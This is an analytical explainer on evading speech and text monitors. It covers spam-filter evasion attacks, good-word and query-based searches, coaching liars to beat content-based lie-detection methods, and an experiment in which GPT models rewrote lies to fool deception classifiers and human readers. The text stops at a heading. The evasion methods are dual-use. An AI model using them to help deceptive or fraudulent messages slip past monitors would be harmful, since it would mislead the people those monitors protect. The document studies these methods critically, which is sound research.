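# Evading classifiers that monitor speech and conversation

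## What does a speech monitor measure, and what counts as evading it?

A speech monitor is a classifier that scores what people say or write and flags whatever passes a threshold. Banks use these monitors to look for phone fraud, online platforms use them to look for abuse in chat, and researchers have built versions that look for lies or low mood. *Automatic Detection of Verbal Deception* (Fitzpatrick, Bachenko and Fornaciari, 2015) lists police and border interviews, asylum claims, financial reports, legal depositions and internet scams among the settings where spotting a lie has practical value. People in these settings can find out that they are being monitored, and some change how they talk. A speaker has evaded the monitor if it doesn't flag the changed message and the audience still understands it.

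Monitors cannot observe deceit, anger or fraud directly, so they rely on cues, which are measurable features of speech or text used as evidence, such as a word, the amount of detail or the pitch of a voice. Much of the work on lying assumes that speakers control the meaning they convey but not their linguistic style, an assumption that Fitzpatrick and colleagues state openly. If so, a liar's phrasing will reveal the lie. However, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the fooling of classifiers as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise against it. A cue that separates liars from truth tellers when neither group knows about the monitor may stop doing so once the liars learn what the cue is.

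### From sound to decision

For example, a phone company might run a small filter over its calls to find callers who are about to leave and pass them to a specialist team. When a caller says "I want to cancel", the phone system records the audio and speech recognition software transcribes it. An ordinary transcript loses pitch, loudness and hesitation, and a word that the software mishears stays wrong at every later step. Written chat is already text, so it enters the process after transcription.

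The filter then reduces the transcript to features. It gives "cancel" a weight of +2, "refund" +1.5, "thanks" −1 and every other word 0. It adds up the weights and flags any call that scores 2 or more. "I want to cancel" scores 2, so the software transfers the call. Other systems might block a message, freeze a payment or send the transcript to a human reviewer.

Real monitors differ mainly in the middle of this chain. The crudest kind is a word list, which matches strings of letters and ignores the surrounding context, so "please don't cancel my order" triggers the same match as "cancel".

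The phone company's filter is a bag-of-words model, so called because it throws the words together and disregards their order. In practice an algorithm learns the weights from examples that people have labelled. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, for years the most popular method of filtering junk email:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

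The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word in the message adds a term, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each class.

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained on a large body of general text and then on labelled examples of the task. It represents each word in the context of the words around it, so with suitable examples it can learn that "cancel" and "don't cancel" have opposite meanings. A prompted large language model can be used without further training on the task. The operator gives a general-purpose model the transcript and a written question, such as whether the caller means to end the contract, and the model returns a label or a rating. It can recognise paraphrases and use earlier turns of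 the conversation, but its answers also depend on how the operator worded the question.

Acoustic models work from the sound itself: pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses, or patterns that a neural network finds in the recording. One that uses only those features has no direct measure of what the words mean. A caller who finds a politer phrase for leaving but says it in the same irritated voice has changed little that such a model measures. (Tampering with the audio signal is a different technique from talking differently.)

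### Counting the errors

Four calls are enough to show how people grade a monitor.

| What the caller says | Leaving? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to cancel" | yes | 2 | yes |
| "I'd like a refund, I'm leaving" | yes | 1.5 | no |
| "Please don't cancel my order" | no | 2 | yes |
| "That's sorted, thanks" | no | −1 | no |

Recall is the share of target cases that the monitor catches, here one of two. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, also one of two. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here two of four. Recall and the false alarm rate depend on the threshold. If the company lowers it to 1.5, the filter catches both leavers, but in a larger set of calls it would also flag more people who only wanted a refund.

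AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank cases and doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The four calls give four pairs of a leaver and a stayer. The leaver scores higher in two pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

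Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to misread. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise spam text messages and tested it on 558 of them. It caught 66 of the 71 spam messages, a recall of 93%, and flagged 2 of the 487 legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Its accuracy was 98.75%. A filter that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 87% on the same messages, with a recall of zero. If spam were rarer, that filter's accuracy would be even higher.

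These figures come from ordinary messages, so they don't show what happens when people write with the monitor in mind. Hummel and colleagues also tried a few mild, fixed edits on a small set of spam messages, and none of the examples they show was reclassified as innocent. This is weak evidence that the classifier resists evasion, because they didn't adjust the edits in response to its scores.

### Evasion as a search

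Suppose the first caller says instead, "I won't be renewing, thanks". The score falls from 2 to −1 and the call is not flagged, though any human listener would understand that the customer is leaving. Removing the cue "cancel" lowers the score to 0, and adding the reassuring word "thanks" lowers it to −1. Either change alone would have been enough, since "I want to cancel, thanks" scores 1. A the sentence from a caller who wants to cancel and get a refund scores 3.5, and adding one "thanks" lowers it only to 2.5, so that call is still flagged. In the table above, the rewording reduces recall to zero and the AUC to 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

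The general problem has a compact form. Let x be what the speaker would have said and x′ what they say instead. The evader looks for the x′ that will

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) < threshold and meaning(x′) ≈ meaning(x).

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave an early version of this for spam. Their adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that makes the filter pass a message, and goes ahead only if the cost is below the gain from getting through. The same weighing of cost against gain underlies strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects can change their features in response to the rule. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define the cost more finely, as a weighted sum of the differences from an ideal message:

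a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the email that makes the best sales pitch, and aᵢ is the penalty for altering feature i. Deleting the product's name would carry a higher penalty than deleting most other words. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) instead has the adversary push the score as low as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original, such as a limit on how many words may change. The evasion with the lowest penalty ends up just under the threshold, whereas pushing the score as low as possible leaves a margin, which is useful to an adversary unsure where the threshold lies.

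Both approaches use changes in wording to measure changes in meaning, which is unreliable. Replacing "cancel" with "continue" in the caller's sentence alters one word and brings the score to 0, but the sentence then says the opposite of what the customer wants. Requiring separately that the meaning be preserved avoids this, but then someone has to judge whether it was preserved, and for whom. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody could detect from changes that merely preserve the content. In their example, viewers of a pirated stream of a boxing match put up with odd cropping and obvious borders because they want to see the fight, so the pirate needs only to preserve the content. Friends who share a private slang are in a similar position. A fraudster on the phone has far fewer choices of x′, because the victim must understand the message and also find nothing strange in it.

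A customer who says "I won't be renewing, thanks" out of habit, unaware of the filter, gets the same score as one who chose those words to get past it. The filter has missed both customers, but only the second has evaded it. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition of adversarial examples that depends on this difference, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. An operator cannot tell the two customers apart from the score alone, so counting evasion in the field requires some evidence of intent or of a change in behaviour.

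Some ways of defeating a monitor fall outside the definition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion, which happens after a model goes into use, from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training. Someone who slipped mislabelled calls into the phone company's training data until the word "cancel" no longer raised the score would be poisoning the filter. Silence also keeps the score down, but it doesn't convey the meaning. A customer who posts a letter does convey the meaning, but through a channel that the monitor does not cover.

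The line between switching channels and evading a monitor can shift. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers in 2005 began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not score it. Defenders responded with software that extracted the words from the images, and the spammers then added visual noise to defeat the extraction. Putting text in images had been a change of channel, but it became evasion once filters could read the images.

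### What the evader knows

The difficulty of the search depends on what the evader can learn about the monitor. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works but may be able to submit inputs and watch the results. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing, because an attacker always knows roughly what the system is for and can therefore guess which features might matter. For example, a caller can guess that a retention filter responds to "cancel".

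Early spam experiments measured these differences. Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated adversary complete knowledge of a naive Bayes filter and let it make up to 20 changes to each message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails in one collection before any tampering. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add words, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations. The paper reports no check by readers that the altered emails still made sense, so some of the 408 that evaded the filter may no longer have been usable spam.

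Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic for an attacker to have complete knowledge of a filter, and asked what an attacker could do without it. Their good-word experiments used two filters trained on half a million Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. Both models use weights and a threshold, but they learn the weights differently. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false alarm rate of 10%, then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

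Adding random dictionary words would make an attacker's spam more likely to be caught, because so much spam already contained random words that they counted as evidence of spam. Adding common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Choosing words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in public collections of spam reduced the number to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy, without testing either filter. An attacker who could see whether test messages got through needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. With a faster search, the attacker needed 59 and 20 words and roughly 3,000 to 4,300 tests.

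On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. It was also slightly harder to evade by guesswork, but much easier to evade when attackers could test messages against it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to its weights. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail carried 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the strongest such feature in the naive Bayes filter. An attacker who can find such features needs very few of them, so which filter is safer depends on how much feedback the attacker gets.

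Lowd and Meek's other paper examines what an attacker can achieve from yes-or-no decisions alone. They prove that, for a filter that sums weights over the presence or absence of words, a manageable number of tests always finds an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes. In their spam trials, the result was within 17% of the minimum more than half the time. Those figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes, and 28% against maximum entropy, in which the search could not start.

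Attention moved to neural networks about a decade later, after researchers found that a network could misclassify an image because of changes too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the field from that discovery. They place its start in 2004, with the work on spam, and NIST finds a precedent as early as 1988. Since the image research, the usual test of a good attack has been whether people can notice the change. That test suits images better than language, because a listener or reader can generally notice a changed word, and what matters is whether they still understand the intended meaning.

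Speech differs from email most in how much feedback the evader gets. A spammer can open an account behind the target filter and send it thousands of test messages, which is little extra work if ten million more follow. A caller or an interviewee has one conversation and may never learn whether the monitor flagged it. They can train a surrogate model on similar data, practise against it and hope that the evasion transfers to the real monitor. Most people have only some idea of which cues the monitor uses, and must act on it while they are talking.

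## Can liars who know the cues talk like truth tellers?

Psychologists have tested this by telling some liars how an interviewer will judge their statements, telling other liars nothing, and comparing both groups with people who are telling the truth. They call a deliberate attempt to defeat the method a countermeasure. The judges are mostly human raters, but they turn a transcript into counts and scores, much as a monitor does. Liars who knew the cues scored like truth tellers with one interview method but mostly fell short with three others, although several of the experiments on those three were too small to rule out a sizeable effect from knowing the cues.

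### Why researchers turned to content

Lie detection traditionally looked for signs of nerves. According to Vrij (2015) in *Deception Detection*, this works badly because truth tellers also get nervous when they think nobody will believe them, and no known way of questioning people makes only liars anxious. In one laboratory study that Vrij reviews, researchers analysed 697 facial expressions and found only 14 microexpressions, which are flashes of emotion lasting a fraction of a second. Six of the 14 came from truth tellers. Voice stress analysis, covered in a later section, applies the same idea to the voice.

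The content of a statement looks more promising because liars and truth tellers produce it differently. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022), a truth teller can search their memory and report what they find, while a liar has to invent a story, keep track of it and avoid saying anything an investigator could disprove. Liars therefore tend to keep their stories short and simple.

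Single cues are still weak. Brennen and Magnussen cite reviews in which people judging lies did only slightly better than chance, and even combining cues did not raise accuracy above about 70%. They also describe simulations, published in 2019, in which Timothy Luke assumed that journals slightly favoured positive results. Under that assumption, the published evidence looked much as it would if people could not spot lies from words or behaviour at all. The most studied cues had the least support.

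Most results below are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and a d of 1 to about 0.76. Psychologists call a d of 0.5 a medium effect, but at that size many liars and truth tellers still have overlapping scores.

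### Criteria-Based Content Analysis

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) is a checklist of 19 features that raters look for in a statement, such as unusual details, reported conversation, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting something. Psychologists developed it to assess children's testimony, mainly in sexual abuse cases, and courts in several West European countries accept CBCA assessments as evidence.

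The checklist is based on the idea that a statement drawn from memory differs in content and quality from an invented one. Some criteria should be hard to fabricate because they take imagination. Others should be rare in lies because liars think they look bad. For example, someone who wants to seem sincere may be reluctant to admit forgetting part of the story. This second reason no longer applies once a liar learns that raters count such admissions in the speaker's favour.

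Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000), in *Effect of Informing Liars About Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, divided 45 people at random into three groups. One group watched a video and described it truthfully. The other two had only an outline of the video and had to pretend they had seen it. One of these two groups also received information about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA). The informed liars had significantly higher CBCA scores than the uninformed liars and about the same scores as the truth tellers. A statistical classifier using the total scores could not separate informed liars from truth tellers, and a British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars to be truthful.

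The experiment averaged 15 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between informed liars and truth tellers. The rise in the liars' scores is better established, because later experiments found it too. *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2004) tested 180 people, from six-year-olds to undergraduates. Some had played a board game while a visitor came in and wiped a blackboard, and others had to pretend that this had happened. An experimenter explained several criteria to each coached liar, showed them a written version, listened to a rehearsal and prompted them for anything they had missed. Coached participants scored higher than those who had only been encouraged to give plenty of detail, except among the six- to eight-year-olds. Truth tellers still scored higher than liars overall.

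CBCA makes many errors even when nobody is trying to beat it. Brennen and Magnussen report error rates based on the upper end of the effect estimated in a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. A threshold that catches 95% of lies also labels 75% of true statements as lies. A stricter threshold that wrongly accuses only 1% of truth tellers catches fewer than 9% of liars.

### Details that an investigator could check

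The Verifiability Approach counts details that somebody could check, such as a named companion, a card payment or a journey past a security camera. Liars know that detailed accounts sound credible, but every checkable detail gives the investigator a chance to expose them. *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) tested the idea on written statements from 38 people. According to Brennen and Magnussen, the liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers but a similar amount of uncheckable detail. A later meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found the same pattern, with a d of 0.49 for checkable details.

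In a companion experiment, *The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who were innocent. Half of the participants learned before writing that the investigator would check whether their details were verifiable. The innocent participants who were warned added checkable details and the mock criminals did not, so the difference between the groups grew. The truth tellers had more real details to give and had not known that these were worth mentioning.

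Brennen and Magnussen are cautious about the method because most of the studies were too small, its originators co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and nobody had shown that it works in the field. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, points out in its guide for practitioners that when an interviewee names a real person as a companion, that person's existence proves nothing unless someone can confirm that they were at the event.

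The Strategic Use of Evidence, or SUE, uses facts the investigator already has. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect entering a shop. Without mentioning the recording, the interviewer asks the suspect to describe the day in their own words, then asks questions that touch on the shop. The interviewer reveals the evidence late and gradually. The cue is a contradiction between the statement and the evidence. Liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts, so they are more likely than truth tellers to contradict evidence they don't know about.

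In a 2016 experiment, Luke, Hartwig and colleagues told some liars how SUE works. Informed liars admitted more of the critical details than uninformed liars but fewer than truth tellers, according to the summary in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2020). Knowing the method helped them only partly, because they still had to guess what evidence the interviewer held. Brennen and Magnussen consider SUE the most promising method that relies on human interviewers. But it needs independent evidence, which a monitor scoring an ordinary conversation usually lacks, and innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too.

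### The Model Statement experiment

A Model Statement is a recording of someone describing an unrelated experience in great detail. The interviewer plays it to show how much the interviewee should say. Both liars and truth tellers say more after hearing it, but earlier studies found that they add different things. Truth tellers add more complications, which are events that made the situation more difficult, such as a broken air conditioner in a hotel. Liars add more common knowledge details, such as seeing the Mona Lisa at the Louvre, and more self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for not being able to say more. Researchers combine the three counts into one score:

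proportion of complications = complications / (complications + common knowledge details + self-handicapping strategies)

For example, a traveller who mentions three complications, one famous sight and one excuse scores 3/5, or 0.6. Lying should lower the score because inventing complications takes imagination and liars prefer to keep their stories simple. Like the CBCA criteria, these details concern the quality of the account, and a rater can count them without checking any facts. Vrij and colleagues therefore predicted that liars who knew about these details could sound like truth tellers.

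The participants were 201 university students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea. The 97 truth tellers described a city where they had stayed for at least two nights in the past year, and the 104 liars described a city from the same set that they had never visited. All of them had up to 20 minutes to prepare, with internet access. The experimenters warned them that anyone who failed to convince the interviewer would have to write a statement.

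The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with eight groups of about 25 people. Participants told the truth or lied, read or did not read a sheet about the Model Statement, and read or did not read a sheet about the three types of detail. Both sheets used extracts from academic articles. The Model Statement sheet explained what it was and why interviewers used it. The sheet on types of detail defined each type, gave examples and explained how it related to lying. Participants could spend as long as they wanted reading the sheets, but received them only after preparing their stories.

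The interviewer asked about planning the trip and then about the trip itself, played a 90-second account of a day at a motor race, and asked both questions again. Raters who did not know who was lying then coded English translations of the transcripts.

Over the whole interview, the average proportion of complications was 0.60 for truth tellers and 0.51 for liars, a small difference (d = 0.26). The difference was larger for information that appeared only after the Model Statement (0.80 against 0.64, d = 0.47). There, truth tellers also gave more details and complications, while liars gave more common knowledge details and excuses (d between 0.37 and 0.53). Neither information sheet significantly changed any of these differences.

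The sheet on types of detail changed only the number of common knowledge details. After the Model Statement, people who had read the sheet gave an average of 0.43 new ones, compared with 0.90 among those who had not. Both truth tellers and liars left out details such as famous sights, which is easier than inventing a mishap.

Vrij and colleagues also compared the informed liars with uninformed truth tellers, which is closer to real life because liars tend to prepare more for interviews. For the new information, most of the differences remained and were small to medium. For the whole interview, the uninformed truth tellers did not differ significantly from the three groups of informed liars in the overall test. The researchers count this result against their prediction, but effective countermeasures would produce the same result. The test, which used only about half of the participants, may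 also have been too weak to find a difference.

The experiment also falls short of proving that the method resists coaching, because the coaching was only partly effective. Participants who read the sheet on types of detail rated their understanding of it at only 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards, 66.3% of them knew that truth tellers report more complications, compared with 47.0% of those who had not read it. A third of the readers therefore did not know the main cue. Their knowledge of the other two types did not improve significantly.

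Vrij and colleagues say that the study had ample statistical power, but they calculated it for the difference between truth tellers and liars. They were asking whether coaching changed that difference, which takes far more people to detect. Splitting the sample by truthfulness and by whether people received a given information sheet leaves about 50 people in each of four groups, so the estimated change in the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.28 standard deviations. If coaching had completely removed a difference of half a standard deviation, a conventional significance test would have detected the change only about four times in ten.

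Raters also judged how plausible each story was overall on a seven-point scale. Truth tellers averaged 4.71 and liars 3.62, a d of 0.80. Truth tellers' stories became more plausible after the Model Statement, while liars' stories hardly changed. This difference in improvement was smaller when the liars had read about the types of detail, a slight countermeasure effect, but the informed liars still sounded less plausible than truth tellers.

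### Clearer instructions and more time to think

The liars may have misunderstood the sheets, or understood them but been unable to adjust their stories quickly enough. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2022) tried to address both problems in two further experiments, reported in *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews*.

The first involved 209 students from the same three countries, 118 telling the truth and 91 lying. The experimenters explained in one information sheet how the interview would use the Model Statement, and ended the other with a plain summary of what a convincing story usually contains. Participants could bring their notes, and all of them spoke through an interpreter, which gave them time to think during each translation. Truth tellers still reported more complications than liars (7.30 against 3.34, d = 0.71). Plausibility separated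 the groups better than any other measure (d = 1.09). Again, the information sheets had no significant effect.

The second experiment took place online during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 113 truth tellers and 108 liars. It dropped the Model Statement and the notes, and only half of the interviews used an interpreter. The interviewer's last question was how to check the account, which let the researchers count checkable sources such as receipts, photographs and named witnesses. The countermeasures worked equally well with or without an interpreter. Truth tellers named more checkable sources than liars (2.92 against 1.70), but the groups barely differed in complications (d = 0.21). The researchers suggest that the online format may have contributed, or that the truth tellers had forgotten their mishaps, since their trips had taken place a year earlier on average. Pandemic restrictions had also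 made the trips uneventful.

The group averages that Vrij and colleagues report do not clearly support the conclusion that liars failed to adjust. The informed liars in this table had read about the types of detail but not about the Model Statement.

| Average number per interview | Uninformed liars | Informed liars | Uninformed truth tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications, first experiment | 2.04 | 4.04 | 6.65 |
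| Complications, second experiment | 2.38 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| Checkable sources, second experiment | 1.36 | 2.08 | 2.76 |

In the first experiment, liars who had read about complications reported about twice as many of them as liars who had read nothing, closing a little under half the gap with uninformed truth tellers. The difference was not statistically significant, because each group of liars had only about 23 people and their counts varied widely. Knowing the cue may also not have caused the increase, because liars who had read only about the Model Statement, on a sheet that did not mention complications, averaged 3.60 complications.

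In the second experiment, the informed liars reported slightly more complications than the uninformed truth tellers. The cue was already so weak that a small, non-significant rise in the liars' complications erased it. These two experiments do not show that coaching works, but they do not rule out an effect that would matter to anyone relying on the cue.

Some liars may not have believed the advice. Vrij and colleagues point to earlier research in which liars thought complications would make them sound less sincere. In the second experiment, only 67.3% of those who had read the improved sheet could say afterwards whether the cue indicated truth or lying, about the same as in 2020.

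### Do checkable cues hold up better?

Vrij and colleagues (2020) suggest why some methods resist coaching. CBCA assesses only the quality of a statement, whereas the Verifiability Approach and SUE link it to outside evidence. A liar can learn to add a certain type of detail, but making a false story agree with camera footage is much harder.

This fits the results for CBCA, the Verifiability Approach and SUE. It does not explain why complications also seemed to resist coaching, since a liar can invent a complication, such as a cancelled boat, as easily as the unusual details that CBCA raters look for. The amount of coaching may account for some of the difference. The coached liars in the 2004 CBCA experiment had a written list, a rehearsal and an experimenter who pointed out what was missing, while the liars in the Model Statement experiments read extracts from journal articles on their own.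 None of these experiments coached liars equally thoroughly on checkable and stylistic cues, so they cannot separate the effect of the type of cue from the effect of the coaching.

The online experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because it measured both kinds of cue in the same interviews. The informed liars changed significantly only on the checkable cue. They named more sources (d = 0.41), even though their information sheet had not mentioned sources. This may be a chance result, because it was one of six measures, it was not part of the registered plan, and the test of all six together was not significant. Vrij and colleagues suspect that the liars felt they had to do something to seem credible. They add that the lies would have been exposed if an investigator had asked to see the photographs and receipts.

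Nobody in the experiment asked people to produce the evidence they mentioned. The raters only counted what people said they could produce, and on a transcript "I have the receipt on my phone" looks the same whether or not the receipt exists. Counting checkable details is therefore a stylistic measure until somebody checks them. It may still work if liars believe that a check will follow, as the mock criminals probably did in the 2014 experiment. A monitor that scores only the transcript loses much of that protection once speakers realise that nobody follows up. The explanation holds best for SUE, where the investigator already has the evidence. It also depends on how hard a cue is to fake, which is modelled formally in the theory of strategic classification.

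Publishing a cue can change how both liars and truth tellers talk, and the gap between them narrows only if liars gain more from the knowledge. A warning that everyone hears, as in the Verifiability Approach, gives honest people a chance to offer details they would otherwise leave out. If only the liars have read about the method, they alone benefit from the knowledge.

A liar also has to know which method the interviewer is using. In CBCA, admitting a gap in memory counts as a sign of truth, but when raters measure the proportion of complications, "The trip was almost one year ago, I really do not remember many details" is a self-handicapping strategy and counts as a sign of lying. Someone who had trained for one method could lower their score on the other, so a countermeasure that works on one set of raters may fail on another set reading the same transcript.

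### From students to suspects

Nearly all of these experiments tested students or schoolchildren, who risked little. Those who told an unconvincing story about a holiday had to write a statement, and in the 2004 study a convincing story earned at most £5 or a present. A suspect who faces prison has more reason to study the method, but perhaps also more trouble staying composed, so it is hard to say which way the low stakes bias the results. A determined liar could probably do better with more preparation. The students had 20 minutes to build a story about a place they had never seen, and in the Model Statement experiments they learned about the cues only after that. A fraudster can rehearse for weeks, base the lie on a real trip, or have a language model rewrite it.

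The experimenters were not independent of one another either. Vrij was a co-author on every coaching experiment described here except the one on SUE. Brennen and Magnussen complain that the originators of the Verifiability Approach helped produce many of its best results, and this complaint applies to some extent to the wider set of studies. Independent groups would need to repeat these experiments with larger samples and with liars who can show that they understood the cue.

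Human coding adds another uncertainty. The Model Statement researchers coded English versions of interviews held in Arabic, Spanish and Korean. A second rater checked samples of the coding, and agreement ranged from acceptable to very good across measures. Plausibility, which was the best cue in both 2022 experiments, was a rater's overall judgement, and agreement on it was among the lowest. Complications, common knowledge details and checkable sources helped to predict it, but the number of details did not. A liar who only added more detail would therefore probably not seem more plausible to these raters.

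Software may pick up on other cues. Brennen and Magnussen describe an algorithm that separated true from false accounts of people's plans for the coming week with 69% accuracy. When human judges could adjust or overrule its decisions, accuracy fell to chance. Brennen and Magnussen think people will inevitably learn to game such systems to some extent. The coaching experiments don't show to what extent, because the liars in them prepared for a human listener and got no score back from a machine.

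## What changes when a language model rewrites the lie?

Coached liars have to remember the advice and apply it while they talk, but someone who submits a written statement can have a language model apply it for them. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested this against human readers and two text classifiers. The rewritten lies were hardest to detect when the language model had information about the judge. In a 2026 follow-up, a language model that was given a classifier's score and could try again got about nine in ten lies past it.

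### The stories and the judges

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a public collection of typed autobiographical accounts. Some contributors wrote about a memorable event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others received only a summary and invented a story to fit it. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 4,542 stories and tested them on another 505, of which 243 were truthful and 262 invented.

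One classifier was a bag-of-words model that used 321 words and short phrases as cues and classified 64% of the test stories correctly. The other was FLAN-T5, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the training stories. Its accuracy was 78%, which is close to normal for the field. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when truths and lies are equally common.

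Some human readers rated how truthful each story was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, and the researchers treated more detail as a sign of truth. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced this heuristic in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. They reasoned that people struggle to combine many weak cues and might do better with the best one alone. In two of their nine studies, readers who judged truthfulness directly were right 50–52% of the time, compared with 65–67% for ratings of detail alone.

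The advantage of judging by detail alone over using several cues is less certain. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated that comparison with 549 people. Readers who used detail alone were 67% accurate when they had an explicit rule for turning a rating into a verdict, and 62.4% accurate without one. Readers who used four cues were 64.2% accurate.

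### Four kinds of rewrite

In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo rewrote each invented story in two ways. For the general rewrites, the researchers asked it to make the story seem truthful to people and keep it about the same length. For the other version, they explained the reasoning behind the Verifiability Approach and asked it to add details that nobody could check. The Verifiability Approach would not count such details in the story's favour, but they might still impress a reader who takes all detail as a sign of truth.

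The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-4o, and gave it information about the judge. For one set of rewrites, the researchers told it that human readers would take detail as evidence of truth. For the other, they described the bag-of-words model, gave the probability of truth it had assigned to the story, and listed the ten words and phrases that mattered most to its decisions. Most of these referred to time. They did not say which counted towards truth and which towards deception.

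The true stories were unchanged in both experiments. The table shows how the classifiers performed on them combined with each version of the lies.

| Version of the lies | Bag-of-words accuracy | Lies it caught | Fine-tuned model accuracy | Lies it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| General rewrite | 64% | 81% | 71% | 65% |
| Extra uncheckable detail | 65% | 82% | 77% | 77% |
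| Aimed at readers | 63% | 77% | not tested | not tested |
| Aimed at the bag-of-words model | 51% | 55% | not tested | not tested |

The language model rewrote only the lies, so accuracy, which also counts truthful statements, understates the effect. The general rewrites lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the share of lies it caught by 15.

The rewrites aimed at the bag-of-words model cut its accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. The share of lies that passed as true rose from about 20% to 45%, so the classifier still flagged most of them. But it was already flagging 54% of the true stories, so after the attack it flagged truths and lies at almost the same rate.

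In the second experiment, GPT-4o produced both sets of rewrites from the same lies, and only the set aimed at the classifier reduced its performance much. Fluent rewriting alone therefore cannot explain the fall to 51%. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the drop to target alignment, the match between the judge a rewrite was designed for and the judge that assesses it.

### How the readers did

In the first experiment, 981 readers each rated ten stories. Those who judged truthfulness directly could not separate the original lies from the true stories (d = −0.07; a negative d means they rated the lies as more truthful). Those who judged detail could, but only slightly (d = 0.30). Verschuere and colleagues had found much larger effects for detail (d between 0.75 and 1.86). Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that their effect was smaller because their true stories had lost detail, as the events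 were up to six months old, and because the earlier studies used interviews designed to draw detail out.

The general rewrites reduced the effect for detail to 0.21, which was no longer statistically significant. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that rewriting made the heuristic ineffective, but the evidence for a drop is weak because the 99% confidence intervals before and after rewriting (0.07 to 0.54 and −0.02 to 0.44) mostly overlap. Readers who judged truthfulness directly rated the rewritten lies as more truthful than the true stories (d = −0.25), so judging detail still worked better than judging truthfulness, by about as much as before.

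The result for the rewrites with extra uncheckable detail is hard to interpret because the paper reports a d of 0.09 for readers who judged detail, but the average ratings and standard deviations in the same table imply about 0.23.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence because it compared two kinds of rewrite directly. All 302 readers judged detail. They could tell true stories from the rewrites aimed at the classifier (d = 0.36) but not from those aimed at readers (d = −0.04), and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.002). This mirrors the classifier's results, as target alignment predicts.

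Length may explain part of the readers' results. The rewrites aimed at readers averaged 242 words and those aimed at the classifier 215, and readers looking for detail will probably find more in a longer text. Both sets were shorter than the original lies, which averaged 275 words, and much shorter than the true stories. A liar who asked for a longer rewrite might have done better. The researchers did not ask the new readers to rate the original lies, so any comparison between the rewrites and the originals relies on the first experiment.

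### Did the rewritten lies keep their meaning?

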